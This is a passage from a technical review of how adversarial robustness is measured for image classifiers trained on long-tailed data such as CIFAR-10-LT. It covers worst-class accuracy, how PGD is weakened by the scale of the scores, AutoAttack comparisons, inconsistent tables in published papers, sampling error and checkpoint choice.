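2. The attacker knows which class is weakest. PGD already requires full access to the network, and anyone with that access and some labelled pictures can estimate the robust accuracy of every class.
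3. A mistake on one class is as useful to the attacker as a mistake on any other.
4. If the attacker picks class c with probability q_c, the network withstands a share Σ q_c × R_c of the attacks. This sum is smallest when the attacker always picks the weakest class, and it then equals the lowest R_c.

Under these assumptions, worst-class robust accuracy equals the share of attacks that the network withstands. Pethick and colleagues state the first step as their model of the attacker and prove the equivalent of the fourth for the loss. The second and third steps are additional assumptions necessary for the argument.

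Robust accuracy on the worst class can be far below the average even when all classes have equal training data. Under 20-step PGD, Pethick and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 averaged 51.4% robust accuracy across the CIFAR-10 classes and had 23.5% on its worst class. On STL10, another ten-class image set, the figures were 36.9% and 5.9%. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when an attack changes its predictions. The TRADES network averaged 46% and scored 23% on its worst class.

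On long-tailed data, worst-class robust accuracy can be close to zero. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, the AWP network scored 0.2% on trucks, so its worst-class robust accuracy is at most 0.2%. RoBal scored 33.1% on trucks, but its worst class may well be another class with a lower score, because its accuracy on trucks was nearly as high as its average on the other classes.

### Objections to the worst class

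The third step of the argument is often false. Pethick and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier that is 99% accurate on average but never recognises a stop sign. The example is persuasive because missing a stop sign is dangerous, whether or not anyone attacks the classifier. It therefore supports giving more weight to classes where mistakes do more harm, which need not be the weakest classes. Suppose a missed stop sign does 100 times as much harm as a missed parking sign, and robust accuracy is 90% on stop signs and 10% on parking signs. The expected harm per attack is 100 × 0.1 = 10 units for stop signs and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 units for parking signs. A malicious attacker would target stop signs, but a designer who worked only on the least accurate class would work on parking signs.

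Some attackers can't choose which class to attack. A smuggler who wants a scanner to miss a particular object has to attack that object's class, even if it is the best defended, so the relevant measure is that class's robust accuracy. Someone who tampers with every image a system processes attacks classes in proportion to how often they occur. The right measure is then an average weighted by those frequencies, even if the head classes dominate it. Zhang and colleagues, like Pethick and colleagues, assume an attacker who can choose rare classes. That is reasonable for a cautious security test, but whether it fits depends on the system.

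The minimum is also noisy. Over three training runs of Pethick and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.2 points for the worst class and less than 0.1 points for the average.

With many classes, methods can be hard to tell apart by worst-class accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Pethick and colleagues found a worst-class robust accuracy of 0% for three of the four methods they tested and 4% for their own. They therefore also report the average over the worst-scoring 20% of classes, which ranged from 6.3% to 7.7%. They call these classes the "20% tail", although they choose them by accuracy and all classes in their main experiments have equal training data.

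Finally, the minimum ignores what happens to all the other classes. Li and Liu trained networks with TRADES and varied the weight of the weakest class in the loss. Increasing it from 0.05 to 0.15 raised worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by only 0.09%, but a further increase to 0.25 lowered both. To judge such trade-offs, they proposed a single score:

ρ = (W′ − W) / W − (A − A′) / A

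Here W and A are the worst-class and average accuracy before a change in training, and W′ and A′ are the values afterwards. Pethick and colleagues' method raised worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.5% to 32.0% and lowered the average from 51.4% to 50.1%. This gives a relative gain of 0.36, a relative loss of 0.02 and a score of about 0.34.

The score works badly on long-tailed data because it divides by W, the starting network's accuracy on its worst class. If W is 1%, a one-point gain on that class counts as much as doubling the average accuracy. If W is 0%, as on CIFAR-100, the score is undefined. Reporting worst-class and average accuracy side by side avoids the problem.

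### What a table should report

Xian and colleagues set out a reporting plan that covers much of what a reader needs, including clean accuracy, overall robust accuracy, balanced robustness, and separate robust accuracies for the head and the tail. They report robust accuracy under both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, give means and standard deviations over several training runs, and cover both the best and the final checkpoint. The head figure is especially useful because readers can use it to check whether improving the tail made the head worse. On a balanced test set, one column can report both overall robust accuracy and balanced robustness.

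A few additions would settle most of the ambiguities described above:

- The number of test images in each class. Without it, a reader can't tell what an overall figure measures or recover a missing one.
- The classes that count as the tail, with their training sizes.
- The robust accuracy of the rarest class and of the worst class, with both named, because they may be different classes and the worst class can change from one method to another.
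- Clean and robust accuracy for every class, at least in a supplement. For CIFAR-10 this takes only ten pairs of numbers per method and attack.

Results for a hundred separate classes are harder to print and read, and each result is less reliable when its class has few test images. For CIFAR-100-LT, Yue instead gives the average for each group of ten classes. These ten averages are enough to show whether robustness declines steadily from common to rare classes or drops sharply among the rarest.

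## Weak attacks and false gains in robust accuracy

Even a complete table of per-class accuracies depends on the attack used to produce it. Any attack can miss harmful changes within the budget, so the measured accuracy of each class is an upper bound. If D_c is the share of class c that the attack could have broken but didn't,

measured R_c = true R_c + D_c

The error in a robustness gap is D_head − D_tail, where each D is the amount by which the attack overestimates robust accuracy for that group. This error can be positive or negative. If the attack misses more adversarial examples in the tail than in the head, the measured gap is too small. A training method that only makes tail images harder for that one attack to break will therefore appear to narrow the gap.

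AutoAttack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, though usually a close one. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) applied a newer attack to published defences, and for eight of them it measured robust accuracy 0.06 to 0.33 points lower than AutoAttack did. These figures are averages over all classes, so the error for a single class could be larger. PGD's errors can be far greater, and some methods for long-tailed data increase them.

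### How the size of the scores weakens PGD

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a score for each class, zᵢ = Wᵢ · f(x). Here f(x) is the list of features that the network extracts from the image, and Wᵢ is a list of weights for class i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ, and PGD tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Wu and colleagues give the gradient of this loss with respect to the features:

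∇L = Σ pᵢ (Wᵢ − W_y), summed over all classes i other than y

Each term moves the features away from the correct class and towards one rival class, with weight pᵢ. PGD therefore normally concentrates on the classes the network is closest to confusing with the correct one.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes neither the ranking of the classes nor the true robustness of the network, but it does change the probabilities. Suppose the correct class scores 4 and two rivals score 2 and 0:

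| Scores | Correct class | Nearer rival | Farther rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times larger: 40, 20, 0 | almost 1 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 |
| Original: 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Ten times smaller: 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

When the scores are very large, the probabilities of the other classes approach zero and so does the gradient, which is called gradient vanishing. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Zero has no sign, so PGD then leaves the colour value unchanged.

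Wu and colleagues measured the share of zeros in the pixel gradients as they enlarged the scores. It levelled off near the network's clean accuracy, not at 100%. According to the formula, when the network already misclassifies an image, some wrong class has a probability near 1 and the gradient stays large. The gradient vanishes on correctly classified images, which are the ones the attack still has to get misclassified.

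Very small scores cause a different failure, direction averaging. All C probabilities approach 1/C, and the gradient becomes W̄ − W_y, where W̄ is the average of the weights over all classes. This direction depends only on the correct class, so it is the same for every truck image at every step, even for a truck very close to the boundary with airplanes. Twenty steps achieve little more than one, because the later steps do not adjust to the individual image.

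To test the effect of scale, Wu and colleagues divided all the weights of a trained network by 10^κ for a range of values of κ. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack did not change. Accuracy under PGD was lowest near κ = 0, the network's original scale, and rose as κ increased or decreased from there. AutoAttack is much less sensitive to scale because one of its losses does not depend on the overall scale of the network's scores, and one of its component attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

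### Methods that resize the scores

Methods for long-tailed data are especially prone to these failures because many of them change the scores class by class. In an ordinary network, rare classes tend to have smaller weights Wᵢ, which puts them at a disadvantage. One remedy is to resize the weights after training, and Wu and colleagues tested two versions of this. Rescaling divides Wᵢ by nᵢ^τ, where nᵢ is the number of training images in class i and τ is a tuned constant. Normalisation divides Wᵢ by a power of its own length.

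At an imbalance ratio of 50 and τ = 0.5, for example, rescaling would make airplane scores 71 times smaller and truck scores 10 times smaller. The difference between the two factors helps the network recognise trucks. The shrinkage that all classes share doesn't change predictions, but it pushes PGD towards direction averaging.

The following results are for CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, over all classes:

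| Change to standard adversarial training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Rescaling by class size after training | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |
| Normalisation after training | 72.70% | 36.57% | 29.77% |
| Training loss weighted towards rare classes | 64.33% | 34.53% | 29.01% |
| Class-size term subtracted from each score after training | 74.25% | 31.95% | 30.45% |

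Rescaling seems to add 9.75 points of robust accuracy under PGD, but the gain is only 0.08 points under AutoAttack. The gain from normalisation falls from 7.27 points under PGD to 1.62 under AutoAttack. Both methods' gains in clean accuracy are real, since clean accuracy is measured without an attack.

The last method shifts each score by a constant that depends on class size, rather than multiplying the score. Its gain is the smallest of the four under PGD, at 2.65 points, but the largest under AutoAttack, at 2.30 points.

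### The cosine classifier

RoBal, Wu and colleagues' method, uses a cosine classifier, in which each score is a fixed constant times the cosine of the angle between the weights and the features. They chose this design partly because it gave a smaller boundary error under AutoAttack, but later work found that it also makes the PGD attack weaker.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) added RoBal's components to adversarial training one at a time, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT. CW in the table is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses differences between scores instead of softmax probabilities. LSA is another attack that Yue and colleagues used to look for weaknesses PGD misses.

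| Training method | PGD | CW | LSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax (AT-BSL) | 31.91% | 31.45% | 32.25% | 29.48% |
| Balanced softmax and cosine classifier | 34.73% | 30.27% | 29.94% | 28.43% |
| Complete RoBal | 35.93% | 31.05% | 31.10% | 29.54% |

Adding the cosine classifier raised accuracy under PGD by 2.82 points but lowered it under the other three attacks. The full RoBal method beat AT-BSL by 4 points under PGD but by only 0.06 points under AutoAttack. RoBal also took almost twice as long to train per epoch, so Yue and colleagues recommended AT-BSL.

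A simple change to PGD recovers much of its strength. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, multiplied RoBal's scores by 10 while generating the attack, then tested the unaltered network on the resulting images. At an imbalance ratio of 50, RoBal's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 38.46% to 33.54%. The drop was between 4.7 and 5.5 points at all four ratios they tested on CIFAR-10-LT, from 10 to 100.

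The correction also changed which method came first. REAT, Li and colleagues' own training method, scored 36.20% under ordinary PGD, behind RoBal, but led RoBal by 32.08% to 31.14% under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues did not run the adapted attack on REAT, which has no cosine classifier, so the AutoAttack figures are the fairer comparison.

Both papers attribute the problem to gradient vanishing, saying that the cosine classifier makes the gradients small, but Wu and colleagues' formula is more consistent with direction averaging. PGD ignores the size of the gradient unless it rounds to zero. If RoBal's scores had been too large, multiplying them by 10 would have weakened the attack further. Multiplication helps when the scores are too small, because it restores the extra weight on the nearest rivals. Li and colleagues also note that multiplying the scores corrects the signs of the gradients,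 which fits this explanation.

Given these results, RoBal's 33.1% accuracy on attacked trucks in Cho and colleagues' experiment is probably too high, because it was measured with PGD alone. Over all classes, RoBal's accuracy was 6.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while AWP's was 2.1 points lower. The overall drop doesn't determine how much the truck figure overstates accuracy.

### Tail accuracy under AutoAttack

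Many papers report AutoAttack results only as an average over all classes and give tail accuracy only under PGD. Wang and colleagues' paper on their method TAET is an example. At an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET classified 27% of attacked truck images correctly, compared with 19% for AT-BSL, but this comparison used only PGD. TAET's lead in balanced robustness was about a third smaller under AutoAttack, the stricter test, than under PGD (5.31 points versus 8.29). Its lead on trucks may also be smaller under AutoAttack.

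Researchers can report worst-class accuracy under stronger attacks, as Li and Liu did on balanced data with 100-step PGD, CW and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, their method outperformed every method they compared it with by at least 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100.

Xian and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on long-tailed data. Their method, MCAT, discourages training perturbations that move an image's features far from those typical of its class, and it spaces the directions of the class weight vectors evenly. They tested ten methods on the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. The last two columns of the table below give each method's lead over standard adversarial training.

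| Method | Tail, PGD-20 | Tail, AutoAttack | Lead, PGD-20 | Lead, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 11.2% | | |
| AWP | 15.0% | 13.1% | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| RoBal | 16.3% | 13.2% | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| REAT | 17.7% | 14.8% | 4.8 points | 3.6 points |
| TAET | 18.4% | 15.6% | 5.5 points | 4.4 points |
| AT-BSL | 18.6% | 15.5% | 5.7 points | 4.3 points |
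| Self-distillation (Cho and colleagues) | 19.0% | 16.1% | 6.1 points | 4.9 points |
| MCAT | 22.3% | 20.0% | 9.4 points | 8.8 points |

All the tail gains shrink under AutoAttack, but none disappears. The five earlier methods designed for long-tailed data lose 2.8 to 3.1 points between the two attacks, while standard adversarial training and AWP lose less than 2. RoBal keeps the smallest share of its lead, about 59%. Its advantage over AWP falls from 1.3 points to 0.1, which is well within the variation between training runs. On Tiny-ImageNet-LT, RoBal keeps a much larger share of its lead than it does here (3.1 of 3.5 points), and MCAT keeps a slightly smaller share than it does here (8.7 of 9.6).

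PGD also distorts the comparison between the tail and the other classes. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100-LT, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered overall accuracy by 2.8 points and tail accuracy by 1.7, so the robustness gap between the tail and the other classes narrowed by at least a point. For RoBal, the losses were 3.0 and 3.1 points, and the gap hardly changed. The difference between overall and tail accuracy is larger for RoBal than for standard adversarial training, by 1.3 points under PGD and 2.5 points under AutoAttack. PGD therefore understates RoBal's disadvantage by about half.

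Xian and colleagues also tested the tail under AutoAttack at milder imbalance. Here is tail accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at four imbalance ratios:

| Imbalance ratio | RoBal | AT-BSL | Self-distillation | MCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 26.2% |
| 20 | 17.4% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 23.6% |
| 50 | 14.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 22.1% |
| 100 | 13.2% | 15.5% | 16.1% | 21.05% |

MCAT leads at every ratio, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. At a ratio of 100, MCAT's tail accuracy under AutoAttack is 20.00% in the main comparison, 21.05% in this one and 25.6% in a test of one of its settings. This 5.6-point range is larger than MCAT's lead over self-distillation in either comparison.

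Zhang and colleagues also tested the tail classes under AutoAttack and describe their gains as consistent across attacks. Their method, RobustLT, gives rare classes a larger perturbation budget during training. On CIFAR-10-LT, adding RobustLT to each of six training methods raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack. The gain was largest for AT-BSL, from 34.57% to 37.49%. For AWP, accuracy rose only from 27.50% to 27.59%, far less than the variation between runs.

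These experiments therefore show real tail gains, but PGD tends to exaggerate them. The exaggeration varies by training method, so subtracting the same amount from every PGD figure would not rank the methods correctly.

### A consistency check for published tables

A reader can catch some attack errors by comparing a paper's reported results. An image is robust only if every permitted attack fails on it, so a network's true robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest figure any attack gives on the same images with the same budget. AutoAttack should usually give that figure. Another attack may give a slightly lower one by breaking a few images that AutoAttack misses, but a much lower one needs an explanation.

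The main CIFAR-10-LT table in Wang and colleagues' paper has several large exceptions. These are some of its balanced results at an imbalance ratio of 10:

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL | 72.74% | 34.13% | 26.86% | 15.67% | 25.26% |
| RoBal | 73.18% | 33.14% | 27.12% | 13.44% | 24.13% |
| MART | 58.33% | 33.67% | 30.10% | 48.12% | 26.04% |
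| TAET | 74.67% | 39.59% | 35.15% | 57.59% | 30.57% |

The FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack results follow the expected order, but the CW results do not. For TAET, 100 steps of CW left 57.59% of images correctly classified, while a single step of FGSM left 39.59%. CW was therefore a poor attack on that network. If it respected the perturbation budget, 57.59% is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but AutoAttack gives a tighter one of 30.57%.

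For AT-BSL, AutoAttack gives the higher accuracy. If CW stayed within the budget, AT-BSL's true balanced robustness is at most 15.67%, and AutoAttack overestimates it by at least 9.6 points because it missed images that can be broken. Accuracy under CW is lower than under AutoAttack for six of the eleven methods in the full table and higher for the other five, sometimes by more than 20 points.

The paper's description of CW suggests a cause. The main text lists it among the attacks with a budget of 8/255, but the supplement defines it as a search for the change δ that minimises

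‖δ‖₂ + c × f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the change, f is lower the closer the attack is to success, and c sets the balance between them. Colour values must stay in their valid range, but nothing in this formula limits each change to 8/255. Changes beyond the budget could explain why CW broke more images than AutoAttack for some networks. A value of c that is too small could explain the opposite result for others, because the attack then favours small changes even when they don't cause a mistake.

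Other papers use the name CW for a different test. Li and colleagues' CW is PGD within the usual budget, with the Carlini-Wagner loss in place of cross-entropy. For standard adversarial training, AT-BSL, RoBal and REAT, the CW figures from Wu, Yue and Li and their colleagues are mostly 1.5 to 3 points above the AutoAttack figures. Wang and colleagues' CW column is therefore not comparable with CW columns in other papers.

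Their results on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, contain a clearer warning sign. The network trained with TRADES has a balanced accuracy of 18.89% on clean images and 31.18% under CW, but an attack should not make a network more accurate. The supplement's formula is for a targeted attack, which pushes an image towards a chosen class, so accuracy could rise if the chosen class were sometimes the correct one. This is only one possible explanation, and the accuracies alone cannot confirm it.

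Sometimes a single table entry is wrong. When Wang and colleagues varied the step size in training, TAET scored 31.17% and 31.05% under AutoAttack at the two smaller sizes and 37.74% at the largest, where its PGD accuracy was only 36.20%. They interpreted the jump as a gain in robustness, but a recording error is more likely because PGD accuracy had risen by only about a point. Wu and colleagues' comparison also has an odd entry for MMA on CIFAR-100-LT, where its accuracy was 14.54% under AutoAttack, higher than the 12.35% under CW.

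When figures in a row are inconsistent, either at least one of them doesn't measure what its label suggests or at least one attack worked badly. The inconsistency doesn't show which setting is at fault, and the other columns can still be correct. TAET's 5.31-point lead over AT-BSL under AutoAttack doesn't depend on the CW results, but readers have more reason to want an independent test of that lead.

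Similar robust accuracy across several attacks can also be misleading, because attacks that use the same loss can share a weakness. Li and colleagues measured RoBal at 38.46% under 20-step PGD and 38.44% under 100-step PGD. Multiplying the model's output scores by 10 lowered the 20-step figure by almost 5 points, so the close agreement did not show that the attack was near full strength.

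## Test-set size, random seeds and checkpoint choice

Even if an attack found every adversarial example within the budget, the measured robust accuracy of a class would still be an estimate, because the test set contains only a sample of the class's images. The figure would change slightly with a different test sample, a new training run, a different selection of training images, or a different checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). These differences tend to be largest for rare classes.

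### The standard error of one class

If a class has n test images and the network classifies a share p of them correctly under attack, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The measured value lies within about two standard errors of the true one in 95% of samples. For a robust accuracy of 30%:

| Test images in the class | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 27.2% to 32.8% |
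| 100 | 4.6 points | 21.0% to 39.0% |

Cho and colleagues' experiment compared RoBal and AT-BSL on 1,000 test images of trucks. The 11-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2 points, so the choice of test images can't plausibly explain it. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so two networks that differ by 5 points on one class may be equally robust on that class.

The standard error formula is unreliable when accuracy is near zero. If a network gets none of 100 attacked images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a network with a true accuracy of 3% would also miss all 100 about 5% of the time. Pethick and colleagues report worst-class accuracies on CIFAR-100 of 0% for three methods and 4% for their own, so this difference is less certain than it looks.

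### An eight-point lead on 100 trucks

Wang and colleagues report clean and attacked accuracy for eleven methods on the five rarest classes of CIFAR-10-LT at IR 10. They appear, from their figures, to have subsampled the test set the same way as the training set. That would leave 278 test images of dogs, 215 of frogs, 166 of horses, 129 of ships and 100 of trucks.

Of the 110 percentages, 98 match a whole number of images at those sizes, allowing for rounding. Seven of the other twelve are RoBal's. Another looks like a typing error, because TAET's score on attacked ships is printed as 36.34%, while 47 out of 129 ships would be 36.43%. The thinned test set is still only inferred from the printed percentages, and checking Wang and colleagues' published code could confirm or refute it.

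If the inference is right, the comparison between AT-BSL and TAET under 20-step PGD looks like this:

| Class | Test images | AT-BSL | TAET | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 278 | 23.0% | 23.7% | 0.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Frog | 215 | 27.0% | 34.8% | 7.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Horse | 166 | 21.7% | 32.5% | 10.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Ship | 129 | 21.7% | 36.3% | 14.6 points | 5.6 points |
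| Truck | 100 | 19% | 27% | 8.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Mean of the five | | 22.5% | 30.9% | 8.4 points | 2.2 points |

The last column combines the errors of the two networks, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). On trucks, TAET's lead is only 1.4 standard errors, and two equally robust networks would differ by at least that much almost a fifth of the time. TAET's lead in the mean over the five classes is stronger evidence, at almost four standard errors. TAET very probably does better on the tail as a whole, but the table can't show whether it does better on trucks, or by how much. RoBal comes second on attacked trucks, with 20% against AT-BSL's 19%, a difference of one picture.

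These standard errors treat the two networks as if each had faced its own sample of images. In fact, both presumably faced the same ones, and a paired test makes use of that. Let b be the number of trucks that only TAET's network classifies correctly and c the number that only AT-BSL's does, so that b − c = 8. The standard error of the difference is then

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

If b is 8 and c is 0, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and chance would produce such a one-sided split less than 1% of the time. If b is 20 and c is 12, the standard error is 5.6 points and the evidence is as weak as before. Pairing usually helps because images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for the other. It requires the results for each image.

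A thinned test set becomes much noisier as imbalance grows. At IR 100, the same thinning would leave 10 truck images. Each would count for a tenth of the accuracy on its class, and each class counts for a tenth of balanced robustness, so the result on one truck image would change balanced robustness by one point. If every class had the average accuracy, TAET's 7.4-point lead in balanced robustness at IR 100 would have a standard error of about 3 points.

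### Rare skin conditions

Medical data can have the same problem without any artificial thinning. DermaMNIST has 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes, with an IR of 58.66. If the rarest class has s images, the largest has 58.66 × s and the other five have at least s each, so the total is at least 64.66 × s. The rarest class therefore has at most about 155 images for training and testing combined. If a fifth of them went into the test set, it would have about 30 images of that class, and a robust accuracy of 29% would have a standard error of 8 points.

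Wang and colleagues note that all methods vary widely on two extremely rare classes of DermaMNIST. They suggest that TAET may still give such classes too little weight in training, and that more weight might help. Sampling error alone could account for much of the variation. It also affects the average over classes. An error of 8 points in one of the seven classes shifts balanced robustness by 1.2 points, compared with TAET's lead of 1.4 points over AT-BSL.

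### Why the lowest of many scores is too low

Worst-class robust accuracy, which matters most when the attacker can choose the class, has an additional problem. The class with the lowest score is often there partly through bad luck with its test images, so the minimum is biased downward. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy is exactly 30% in every class. The lowest measured score would on average be:

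| Test set | Classes | Images per class | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 18.9% |

On CIFAR-100, a network that is equally robust on every class would still seem to have a class 11 points below the average and a gap of about 23 points between its highest and lowest class scores.

The bias in worst-class accuracy is greatest when many classes are close to the bottom, and it nearly disappears when one class is several standard errors below all the others. The measured value therefore understates true worst-class accuracy more for a network with similar accuracy across classes than for an uneven one, which puts methods meant to even out the classes at a disadvantage. On a thinned test set, rare classes also have the largest standard errors, so they are more likely to come last by chance.

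A tester can remove the selection effect by splitting the test images, using one half to find the weakest class and the other half to measure it. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen class, but it uses half as many images, and another class may actually be weaker. Confidence intervals don't correct the bias, but they show how uncertain a single low score is. To be 95% sure that the intervals for all 100 classes contain the true values, each interval has to extend about 3.5 standard errors in both directions, or 16 points in the CIFAR-100 example.

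Pooling classes reduces sampling error. The ten rarest classes of CIFAR-100, which Cho and colleagues use as their tail, have 1,000 test images in total, so AT-BSL's 12.4% on that group has a standard error of about 1 point. Yue and colleagues average CIFAR-100 classes in groups of ten, partly because the test classes are small. They give the size as 50 images each, although the standard test set has 100 per class. Grouping classes by training-set size also avoids the bias that comes from selecting classes by their test scores. Pethick and colleagues' average over the lowest-scoring 20% of classes keeps some of that bias, and would be about 24% for the even network.

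Noise of this kind can also affect training. Zhao and colleagues regularly attack a subset of the training images and give more weight to classes that score badly. At IR 50, this subset has at most 100 trucks. Because the scores are noisy, especially for tail classes, they average each new score with earlier ones and cap the weights, so that one unlucky measurement can't dominate training.

### Random seeds and discarded images

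A random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images, so two runs of the same method produce different networks. Yue and colleagues trained AT-BSL five times on CIFAR-10-LT. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 31.65%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. A version with data augmentation averaged 34.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so its lead of 2.5 points is far larger than the variation between runs.

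Those standard deviations do not include the error from the choice of test images, because every run used the same test images. That error is 0.47 points for 10,000 images. Training settings can matter more than either source of error. AT-BSL scored 29.48% under AutoAttack with the settings from the RoBal paper and 31.78% with Yue and colleagues' settings, which use more attack steps, more epochs (passes through the training set), larger batches and a stronger penalty on large weights.

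These figures are for all classes combined. Results for a single class can vary much more, as Pethick and colleagues' repeated runs showed for the worst class. Most comparisons of truck accuracy include no measure of this variation.

Repeated results within one paper sometimes hint at the variation. Wang and colleagues report TAET's overall accuracy under PGD at IR 10 as 38.17% in one table and 40.8% in another, with the same clean accuracy of 76.31% in both. The 2.6-point difference is larger than TAET's 1.6-point lead over AT-BSL in the first table. The matching clean accuracy suggests that the network was the same and the attack or the record of it changed.

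Thinning adds another source of chance. At IR 50, the truck class keeps 100 of its 5,000 training images, and a hundred varied photographs will teach a network more than a hundred similar ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated each long-tailed training set at random three times. The figures below are robust accuracies under PGD for the rarest 80% of classes, with the spread over the three sets:

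| Dataset and base method | Without RobustLT | With RobustLT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, standard adversarial training | 13.28% ± 0.27 | 16.32% ± 0.15 | 3.0 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT, REAT | 19.33% ± 1.09 | 20.54% ± 1.07 | 1.2 points |

The gain on CIFAR-100-LT is more than ten times the spread, but the gain on Tiny-ImageNet-LT is about equal to the spread, and three training sets aren't enough to establish it. Comparing the methods on each training set separately would be more sensitive, for the same reason that a paired test on images is.

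Pooling also hides variation in individual classes. If the 80 tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT varied independently, a spread of 0.27 points in their average would correspond to about 2.4 points in each class. Separating the effect of the seed from that of the discarded images would take several training runs on each thinned set.

### Best and last checkpoints

The choice of checkpoint can change the result for a rare class far more than test-set size can, and far more than the seed in the cases with repeated runs. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while the network keeps improving on the attacked training images. This is called robust overfitting. The network increasingly fits the particular perturbed images in its training set, and what it learns from them carries over less well to new images.

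Cho and colleagues, who proposed the self-distillation method, report results for the last checkpoint and for the one with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD. All figures are for CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50. The gap in this table is accuracy on the other nine classes minus accuracy on trucks, calculated as before.

| Method | All classes, best | All classes, last | Trucks, best | Trucks, last | Gap, best | Gap, last |
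|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 35.33% | 28.04% | 33.1% | 15.9% | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| REAT | 35.98% | 28.67% | 29.1% | 11.6% | 7.6 | 19.0 |
| AT-BSL | 35.87% | 29.40% | 22.0% | 8.7% | 15.4 | 23.0 |
| Self-distillation | 38.85% | 37.80% | 36.9% | 36.2% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| AWP | 32.42% | 32.42% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 29.30% | 26.98% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 31.4 | 27.5 |

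Between the best and last checkpoints, RoBal loses about a fifth of its overall robust accuracy but more than half of its accuracy on attacked trucks. REAT and AT-BSL lose about 60% of theirs on trucks. RoBal's gap between trucks and the other classes grows from almost nothing to 13.5 points. Its clean accuracy on trucks falls only from 70.4% to 67.7%, so it still recognises most trucks when they are not attacked.

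Robust overfitting doesn't always widen the gap. With standard adversarial training, it narrows the gap by 4 points, mostly because accuracy on the other classes falls. On CIFAR-100-LT at IR 10, accuracy on the ten rarest classes drops from 12.4% to 9.1% for AT-BSL and from 8.0% to 6.7% for RoBal, a milder decline than on CIFAR-10-LT.

Which method ranks higher can also depend on the checkpoint. AT-BSL leads AWP by 3.5 points overall at the best checkpoint but trails it by 3.0 at the last. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy over all classes, so it may not be the best for trucks. For AWP and standard adversarial training, accuracy on trucks is slightly higher at the last checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test images biases the reported maximum upward, just as a minimum over classes is biased downward. A separate validation set avoids the upward bias,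 but when a class has only 100 images, few are available for validation.

Wang and colleagues evaluated every method at the last of 100 epochs. They report that AT-BSL's robustness peaked around epoch 25 and then declined. TAET trains on unaltered images for its first 40 epochs, so it has only 60 epochs of adversarial training and less time to overfit. Some of TAET's lead over AT-BSL may therefore come from evaluating at the last epoch, and comparing each method at its best checkpoint would show how much.

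### The schedule in RoBal's code

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, and most training schedules lower it towards the end. Wu and colleagues state that they trained for 80 epochs, divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 60 and 75, and evaluated the model from the last epoch, without early stopping. When Yue and colleagues ran the published RoBal code, robust accuracy on test images stayed almost constant after epoch 60. They found this suspicious because robust overfitting is well known on the full CIFAR-10, and a smaller training set should make it worse.

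The code used a different learning-rate schedule from the paper. It started the rate at 0.1, divided it by ten at every epoch after the 60th and by a hundred at every epoch after the 75th, and reached about 10⁻²⁶ by epoch 80. After the first few reductions the weights could hardly change, so the network at epoch 80 was nearly the same as at epoch 60, and the schedule had much the same effect as stopping early.

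Yue and colleagues then trained RoBal with the schedule they took from the paper, although they give the second learning-rate reduction as epoch 70, not 75. With this schedule, robust accuracy fell steadily after the first reduction, as it does on balanced data. A last-epoch result from the original code is therefore closer to a best-checkpoint result, and comparing it with another method's last-epoch result under an ordinary schedule would favour RoBal. Based on Cho and colleagues' figures, the advantage could be about 7 points over all classes and 17 points on trucks.

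## Separating class frequency, lack of data and class difficulty

An accurate measurement of robust accuracy on a rare class still doesn't explain why the figure is low. In CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50, a network could do badly on trucks for any of three reasons:

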